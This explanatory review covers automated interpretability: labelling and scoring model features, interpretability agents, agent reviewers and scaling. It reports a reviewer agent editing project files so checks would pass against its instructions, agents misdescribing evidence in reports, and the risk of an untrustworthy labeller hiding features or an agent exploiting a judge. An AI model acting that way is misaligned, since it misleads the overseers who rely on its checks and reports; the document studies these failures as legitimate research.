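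For "days of the week" this gives 90/√(86 × 108), or 0.93. The score is slightly below 1 because the predictions miss the weak response to "on" and are the same for both days. The vaguer label gets 42/√(86 × 54), or 0.62. Halving all of a label's predictions would not change its score, because correlation ignores scale. In practice, Bills and colleagues computed the score over ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

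OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They reported in their announcement that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, though most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL are long out of date, but most labelling systems still follow the same steps.

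### How long would it take by hand?

Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce recorded how long the manual work takes. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had an expert label 100 neurons of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. For a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 30 million features, that pace would mean

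30,000,000 × 3.6 minutes = 1.8 million hours

or 900 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. A company could hire 900 people for a year, but it would have to do so again for every new model. Checking the labels by hand is expensive too. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of vision models, researchers budgeted about $2.20 to have crowd workers test one label, which would come to $66 million for 30 million features.

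EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. By then, most of the expense was in scoring the labels.

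### Cheaper ways to score a label

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that this is mostly unnecessary for sparse autoencoders. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label mainly needs to indicate when the feature is active at all. They proposed two yes-or-no tests based on this idea.

In detection, a language model reads the label and five excerpts and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. For the invented neuron, a detection test would show the whole sentence about Monday and Friday. A fuzzing test would show it with "Monday" and "Friday" marked, mixed with other sentences with irrelevant words marked.

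The first column of costs below comes from Paulo and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 70B and assumed 100 excerpts per feature for scoring. The second column scales those costs up.

| Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Cost for 30 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $20 | $6,000 |
| Detection | $588 | $176,000 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $203,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $1.1 million |
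| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $5.6 million |

Fuzzing and detection seem to be about as good as simulation for testing labels, and they take less compute. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Detection and fuzzing can give the same label very different scores, which is a reason to run both. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scoring model could match a marked "is" to the label, but it could not predict which sentences would activate the feature, because so many English sentences contain such a verb.

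### A model trained to write labels

Choi and colleagues improved the labels by sampling 25 for each neuron, scoring each one with a small simulator trained for the job, and keeping the best. The labels vary a lot in quality. For a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" inside words such as "stab" and "LAB", four of five sampled labels scored below 0.3, while the fifth, which listed such fragments, scored 0.86.

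They then trained the explainer on the winning labels so that it would write good ones more often. They first trained GPT-4o-mini this way, and it wrote the published labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at about $0.046 per neuron, including scoring. Next they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as an explainer, using labels from that set, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini.

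On the 100 neurons that the expert had labelled, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, even though the expert could see the simulator's scores and revise. The comparison was not quite fair, because the simulator had learned from machine-written labels. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the automatic labels still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Scores evidently depend heavily on the simulator, which also makes these hard to compare with the GPT-2 XL labels' average of 0.151.

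In a system like this, language models write, score and select the labels, and people read few of them. An untrustworthy labelling model could therefore hide what a feature does without anyone noticing.

### Labels that change with the text

All these systems show the explainer a selection of text, and a different selection can produce a different label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem before automatic labelling was common, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each "neuron" in BERT, an early language model. By "neuron" they meant one coordinate of the model's final vector. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those in novels described characters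 pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, though any one of the datasets would have given a clear, convincing label. People also found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons, which suggests that a pattern is weak evidence of a meaningful unit. One cause was that each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore tend to have something in common.

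Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Another remedy is to show the explainer weak activations as well as strong ones, which Paulo and colleagues found usually helps. When their explainer saw only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it described one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. With excerpts from the whole range, it added "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a broad sample can obscure the pattern. A feature that responds to leftovers and other food got a vague label about prepositions and articles from the broad sample, with a detection score of 0.54, while the label from the top excerpts scored 0.89.

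Labels based on a wide sample of mostly English text can still fail to hold in other languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) examined labels from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. These features failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as they failed on an English paraphrase. This figure is an upper bound because Karne selected features that already responded in English and Russian.

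The selection does not affect a second comparison. Serbian is written in two alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss, yet the features missed Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. Someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could not learn of such gaps from the label.

Scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare designs. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%. Detection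 was the most stable test and fuzzing the least stable.

Averages over many features hid most of this variation. But the ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Researchers who use scores to choose individual features to study are therefore partly choosing at random. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check how stable their scores are before attributing a difference to the autoencoder.

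### High scores for wrong labels

A label can also score well and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model list words and phrases that fitted each label, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated it.

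On average, neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels (a precision of 0.64), and only half of what activated them fitted the labels (a recall of 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The original score did not predict which of these labels would do well.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The original scoring method uses five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the wrong half of the label doesn't lower the score.

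One remedy is to generate text from the label and check whether it activates the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this test in *SAEExplainer* to train an explainer model. The explainer receives the feature's direction, inserted into its own residual stream, and proposes several labels. A second model writes text to fit each label, and the researchers measure how strongly the text activates the feature. They then train the explainer to prefer labels whose text activated the feature over plausible labels whose text did not, and repeat the process once.

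The resulting labels beat those that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for Neuronpedia on most measures. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues' labels scored 46 out of 100 on whether text written from them activates the feature, against 40 for Claude's and 39 for GPT-5's. Neuronpedia's default label for one feature was a general description of coding syntax, and a sentence written from it produced an activation of zero. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from it activated the feature more strongly than any text on record. However, the training could encourage labels that are too narrow. It rewards the highest activation among the texts, so a label that covers only one of a feature's triggers can still receive the full reward.

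### Labels for what a feature does

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether labels identify neurons that the model uses. For example, if some neurons carry the year, patching them from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, except those involving numbers, patching neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept had no more effect than patching as many random neurons. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test prompts had much larger effects, so useful neurons existed and the labels had missed them. But they never found a single neuron that changed the model's answer by itself, so neurons may also be the wrong unit for this test.

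Labels written from activating text describe only what turns a feature on. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, added two ways of finding out what the feature does next. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix U that normally converts the residual stream into logits:

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

Here LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and the largest entries of w belong to the tokens the feature promotes most directly. TokenChange instead sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. With both methods, an explainer model turns the list of tokens into a label.

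The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words the feature promotes. One feature in the study is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features that had both a good text-based label and a good token-based label, the two labels were similar for only 41.

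Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, labels from activating text passed 49% of the time, VocabProj labels 57% and TokenChange labels 55%. In a second test, of how well labels predict what activates a feature, labels from activating text did better than the other two. Combining all the evidence gave the best results on both tests, usually by several percentage points.

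Token-based labels need no activating text, so they can also describe "dead" features, which never activate on the text that researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from these labels, or directly from the promoted and suppressed tokens, and activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tested, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the start-of-text marker, so it is unclear whether these features matter in ordinary use. The approach also works poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track position.

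Paulo and colleagues found more evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other. The effects on the output tended to be slightly easier to describe for features with poor fuzzing scores. Some labelling systems now use both kinds of evidence. For example, the prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the explainer activating excerpts and a list of promoted tokens, with instructions to rely mainly on the excerpts and use the tokens only if they show a clear pattern.

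### Tests that are too easy

Detection scores depend on the excerpts in which the feature is inactive, and these are usually chosen at random. For example, a feature might respond to "bank" only in text about money but be labeled "the word bank". Random excerpts rarely contain the word, so a scoring model that follows this label will get nearly every answer right. An excerpt about a river bank would reveal the mistake. Paulo and colleagues pointed out this weakness in their own method and suggested taking the inactive excerpts from text that activates a similar feature, one whose direction in the autoencoder is nearby.

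Random excerpts are still common in label tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses ten random excerpts and four that activate the feature. A scoring model that answered "no" every time would usually be right on ten out of 14, or 71%. *DECODE* (2026), a method for diagnosing faulty labels, gives each feature three labels and each label three scores, but its inactive excerpts are also random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the harder test, scoring each label once against random excerpts and once against up to 50 excerpts in which a similar feature was active and the labelled one was not. Two language models scored each other's labels so that neither would grade its own.

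Some tests can even be passed without reading the labels. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 Small. The program that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in each wrong example, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

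OpenAI's original data has a similar weakness. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. Chen got 0.23 without labels, by predicting 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for everything else. Much of a simulation score can therefore come from knowing which excerpts activate the neuron, without knowing which words in them do.

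Chen fixes fuzzing by choosing the number and position of marks the same way for right and wrong examples. The counting rule then did no better than chance, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scoring models, hardly changed. The model's accuracy had apparently not depended on the number of marks. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong. Absolute scores are harder to trust, particularly since autoencoders can score almost as well on networks with random weights as on trained networks. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without reading the label.

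The labels do contain information about the features. Chen cut new excerpts at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to whether it was active, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features. The average correlation was 0.33 when Jev used the correct labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features.

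## Can AI agents carry out a whole interpretability investigation?

AI agents can already take an investigation from the first guess to the final report, but they often test their conclusions badly or not at all. An interpretability agent is a language model that forms a hypothesis, chooses and runs an experiment, and uses the result to decide what to try next, whereas a labelling system runs the same steps for every feature.

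### From fixed steps to a loop

An early example was MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study vision models. The prompt for a MAIA-style agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) sets out the procedure. The agent first sees the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It can then create new images with an image generator, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response to each. Its instructions are to keep experiments small and to update its hypotheses after seeing the results. After 25 rounds, it must give a description and a short label for the neuron.

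Suppose the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs on grass. A system that only reads these examples can't tell whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass. An agent can test this by requesting a picture of a dog on sand and another of an empty lawn.

MAIA originally used a vision version of GPT-4 and had to fit the code for each experiment into a single function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced a successor, SAIA, that writes code more freely and can reuse results from earlier experiments.

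Nobody knows for certain what a neuron in a real model does, so researchers also tested agents on problems with known answers. In the benchmark *FIND* (2023), an agent queries a function and writes a description of it. For example, it might enter "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru" and look at the outputs. Researchers then compare the description with the true one, or check how well it predicts the function's outputs. They concluded that the language models of 2023 were unlikely to automate even this kind of task robustly on their own. Agents cannot see inside the functions in *FIND*, so the benchmark does not test whether they can analyze a network's internal workings.

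By 2025, agents had become part of everyday research. Three researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published practical lessons from having agents run open-ended experiments. Goodfire also released Scribe, a tool that lets coding agents work in notebooks and records their code and its output.

Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test most claims by intervening on the model. Tan said that general coding agents such as Claude Code would already look for a circuit if asked, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Four studies from 2026 suggest how far to trust the agents.

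### Agreement with published explanations

One way to test an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* applies this test to six published analyses, using an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The analyses include indirect object identification in two models and a 64-head circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box.

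The agent received a list of circuit components and 20 prompts, and had to work out what each component did. It did not have to find the circuits itself. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts and use the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate layer to show which words score highest at that point. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and requested more experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components with similar explanations, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to those the human researchers had published.

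The agent came fairly close to the experts, though it rarely matched them completely. A much simpler system, which gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in a single pass, did about as well. Perhaps choosing its own experiments did not help the agent much, or perhaps the scoring missed the benefit. The agent did run sensible experiments, such as replacing the people in a sentence with a company and its client to see whether a head still behaved the same way, but a comparison of final explanations does not measure the quality of the experiments.

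The published explanations are not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. In a follow-up check of 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent would have lost points for describing this head more accurately than the experts had.

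A more serious problem is that Claude may remember the published results. When the researchers asked it about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what they did. During the investigation, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so someone reading the transcripts would probably not have noticed that it knew the circuit. For the box task, Claude showed no sign of knowing the published result but could still guess something close to it.

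To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of its experiments. They gave it

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

and increased α from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the indirect object task barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the experiments, since an agent that only recited the paper would have been unaffected by noise. The flat stretch is harder to interpret. The real pattern may still have been visible under the noise, or Claude may have filled the gaps from memory.

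### A test that needs no expert

The same researchers proposed a test that does not depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. The researchers exchanged the weights for where a head attends (query and key) and, separately, those for what it writes (value and output). They defined the distance between two heads as

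d = ½ · (√JSD after exchanging query and key weights + √JSD after exchanging value and output weights)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's predictions changed. They then scored each grouping of heads with a standard formula. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

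s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 0.2 means that a head is 20% closer to its own group than to the next closest group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The table gives the average over all heads in a circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
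| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but the experts usually did better, especially on the large circuit in LLaMA-7B. Results varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts, so the test could help researchers choose among several runs. However, the test scores only the groups, so an agent that put all the Name Mover Heads together but misdescribed what they do would still get full marks.

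### Good hypotheses, weak tests

Another way to avoid memorisation is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 small transformers from InterpBench, a collection of networks with known circuits, and wrote down what each of the 163 components does. One network reads a sequence of letters and outputs the fraction that have been "x" so far. An MLP in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

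Their agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It first writes and runs code to observe the component, then proposes a hypothesis, and plans and runs an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another, up to three in all. Finally, it assigns each component one of five roles, describes what the component does and says what task the whole network performs.

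| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks with the right task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores overstate how well the agents did. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same role, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model averaged only 0.59 on them.

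Khan and colleagues examined a sample of 17 components to find the cause. The agents' tests were weaker than their hypotheses. For the three proprietary models, human raters gave the hypotheses an average of 1.94 out of 2 for how well they followed from the observations. But in one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that did not cover the part about earlier words. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often did not fully check the hypothesis.

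An agent can give the right answer without having tested it. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, which used the same Claude model without HyVE's prescribed steps, on 31 of the networks. Each system identified the right task 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

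They also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. The paper on this circuit came out after the proprietary models' reported training cutoffs. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the tasks of the artificial networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component's correlation with the answer as proof that the component helped produce it. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that a good score on small artificial networks, which had about two components each, is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a real model.

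### Searching for a feature

In these two studies, someone else had already located the circuit. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) has agents do the search as well, though for a single feature. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes texts that do and don't involve the concept, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. The benchmark has 20 such tasks, each with a reference feature that experts chose.

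Each submission gets three scores:

Rank = 100 · 2r₀ / (r + r₀)

Activation = 100 · max(0, 2A − 1)

Steering = 100 · max(0, T − T₀) / 4

Here r is the feature's average position when all features are ranked by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept, and r₀ is the position of the experts' feature. If the experts' feature is 10th and the agent's is 30th, the agent gets 50. A is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. For the last score, the researchers add the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. T is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the resulting text. T₀ is the higher of two other ratings, one for text written without steering and one for text written with a random direction added.

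| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents found features that separated the concept from other text almost as well as the experts' features did, but the agents' features had only about half the effect on the model's writing. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to find features with causal power. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents' tool showed only activations, so they could not try steering before submitting a feature. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features that people already used for steering.

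The agents also misread evidence they had. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that responded more strongly to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81), although it had made the comparison itself. GLM-5.2, which had to find a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one that responded strongly to a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible in its report. On another task, however, Claude Opus 5 rejected a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, after testing it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and finding that it responded to the letters rather than the animal.

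Newer models will probably do better. Across the models in the study, scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of AI capability.

### Reviewers for the agents

If agents leave out tests and misread results, someone has to check their work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner, Chenhao Tan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code and Scribe to build a checking agent, MechEvalAgent. It reads the report, inspects the code and data, and reruns the experiments. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new data or other models.

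Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating published research and ten investigating open questions, and people had written the other ten. Three of the researchers reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one person per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found, and 51 that they had not. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%.

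Some of the problems were obvious. One agent replicated the work on indirect object identification and wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. The human reviewer of that project noted only that the justification was insufficient. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72.

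People's projects had similar faults. One published repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, mostly because their code did not run properly.

Some of the 51 extra problems may not be real errors. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a failure in any one run counted, which makes it likely to report more problems. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether repeating a block of code for new inputs makes it redundant. The researchers rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own system.

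Still, a reviewer like MechEvalAgent relieves part of the bottleneck. A person took 2.2 hours on average to review a project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. Many of the problems it reports are also easy to confirm, such as code that uses only 20 examples.

MechEvalAgent missed 20 problems that people found. In one case, a report presented a neuron's score on one translation task as its average over all tasks. In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Such edits could make a project look better than it was. Bai and colleagues responded by tightening the prompts, restricting file access and adding version control. In the talk, Chenhao Tan conceded that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate an agent like this.

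Barez and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of machine-written explanations, perhaps 5%, without telling them which ones the automated checks have flagged. They also suggest planting misleading mechanisms to see whether they fool the software. Random checks matter because a model's systematic error can affect every explanation it writes. But 5% of a dictionary of 30 million features is 1.5 million explanations, which would take one person 45 years to check at the pace of Transluce's expert. Checking a few thousand would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but would probably miss a rare error in a feature that matters for safety.

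Automated reviewers therefore ease the bottleneck for questions with definite answers, such as whether the code runs and reproduces the reported number. For questions of interpretation, the bottleneck mostly shifts to people deciding when to trust the reviewer.

### Could a score replace the reviewer?

One argument for expecting full automation is meant to avoid any need for reviewers. It assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers at well-defined projects, and goes roughly as follows.

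1. A method that reveals how a model works should help someone predict the model's behaviour more accurately or cheaply than testing it from the outside.
2. Researchers can write many prediction tasks without understanding the model, as long as they can check the answers. For example, they could ask how well the model would do with the best possible prompt, which training example would improve it most, or whether a prompt that defeats its safeguards on one request will work on others.
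3. They can therefore score any interpretability method by how much it helps on tasks that its inventor has not seen, and have AI agents invent methods that score higher and higher.

A simple version of the score would be the average, over the unseen tasks, of

(accuracy with the method − accuracy without it) + c · (compute without it − compute with it)

where c sets how much a saving in compute is worth. One agent develops the method and applies it to the model once, to produce something like a dictionary of features. A second agent then attempts each task with and without the result. The cost of the initial analysis does not count, which favours a general description of the model over a separate trick for each task.

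The argument's main strength is that nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. The scoring also subtracts whatever an agent could achieve without looking inside the model, so a guess like those Claude Code made from examples would earn no credit. But it is hard to design tasks where looking inside the model makes a difference. Khan and colleagues built their benchmark specifically to test explanations of circuits, but Claude Code matched HyVE on the overall task while intervening on fewer than half of the networks.

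A method could also get a high score without telling people anything about how the model works. For example, the winning method could be another neural network that reads the activations and predicts the answers. That might be useful for monitoring, but researchers would then have two networks to explain. The results on *SAEScientist-Bench* are another reason for caution, because the agents came close to the experts on the property they could measure but fell far short on the one they couldn't.

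The answers to some of the most important questions are hard to check. For example, it is hard to verify whether a model is pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because the behaviour that would reveal it might appear only after the model has been in use for a long time. Researchers could have another model judge the answers, but an agent that optimises for a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The argument makes it plausible that agents will automate the search for tools that predict behaviour, but it gives much less reason to expect that they will automate explanation, or that tools developed on tasks with easily checked answers will work on other tasks.

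### Corrections as the test

In January 2026, Fazl Barez's research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposed judging explanations by whether they help experts in fields such as medicine or law, who know nothing about neural networks, find and fix a model's mistakes. It describes planned experiments but reports no results.

In its main example, a doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, and then asks what the model took into account. An agent passes that question to an "investigator", a language model trained to read the medical model's activations. Researchers would train the investigator on cases with known answers, for instance by telling the medical model to speak as Harry Potter and teaching the investigator to recognise this from the activations. The investigator reports that age and heart condition mattered most but that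 hair colour also played a part, and the doctor objects to the use of hair colour.

The agent then chooses a way to remove it. One option starts from the question "Is hair color influencing the decision?" and the desired answer, "No". The system calculates how the medical model's activations would have to change for the investigator to give that answer, then adjusts the medical model's weights to match. Before making a change, the agent is supposed to try several methods on separate test cases and pick the one that fixes the problem with the fewest side effects. The change is permanent, so that the model also improves for later patients.

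Barez argues that the outcome of such a correction provides the ground truth that interpretability lacks. On this view, the agent found the right components if changing them fixes the mistake. But ordinary fine-tuning can also fix a mistake without anyone knowing which components caused it, so a successful correction is weaker evidence than Barez suggests.

The investigator also has a conflict of roles, because it both guides the change and helps to check it. The medical model could end up with activations that make the investigator answer "No" while hair colour still affects the decision. As partial protection, the agenda calls for tests on varied patients and checks that the model has not replaced one factor with a stand-in, such as using date of birth instead of age.

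The planned experiments would use models with deliberate defects, such as backdoors, biases and false facts. Experts would look for the defects with and without the system's explanations, and the researchers would count how many they catch and how often they raise a false alarm. This would test fairly directly whether the explanations are useful, and it is more demanding than asking whether they sound convincing. The same models would also suit agents that audit models for hidden behaviour.

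It would not protect a model from an expert who is wrong. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and proposes steering the model towards it in similar cases. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, and a model that had learned this correction might send a patient with a clot home to rest.

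## Do the methods still work on the largest models?

Researchers can now run their main methods on models that companies sell to the public, but each method explains only a small part of what such a model computes. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how the models do it, could widen as models grow.

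In the surveys' broad sense, a method "scales" if it meets four requirements on a larger model: it runs with a practical amount of computing, needs little extra human work, explains a large share of the model's computation, and explains complicated behaviour as well as simple tasks. No method so far does well on all four.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. The skill they chose, which smaller models lacked, was giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A seven-billion-parameter model from the same family picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, while Chinchilla did so 68% of the time.

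Compute was not much of an obstacle. The logits depend on the sum of what all components write into the residual stream, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate every component's direct effect from a single run per prompt. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct answer's letter. Patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

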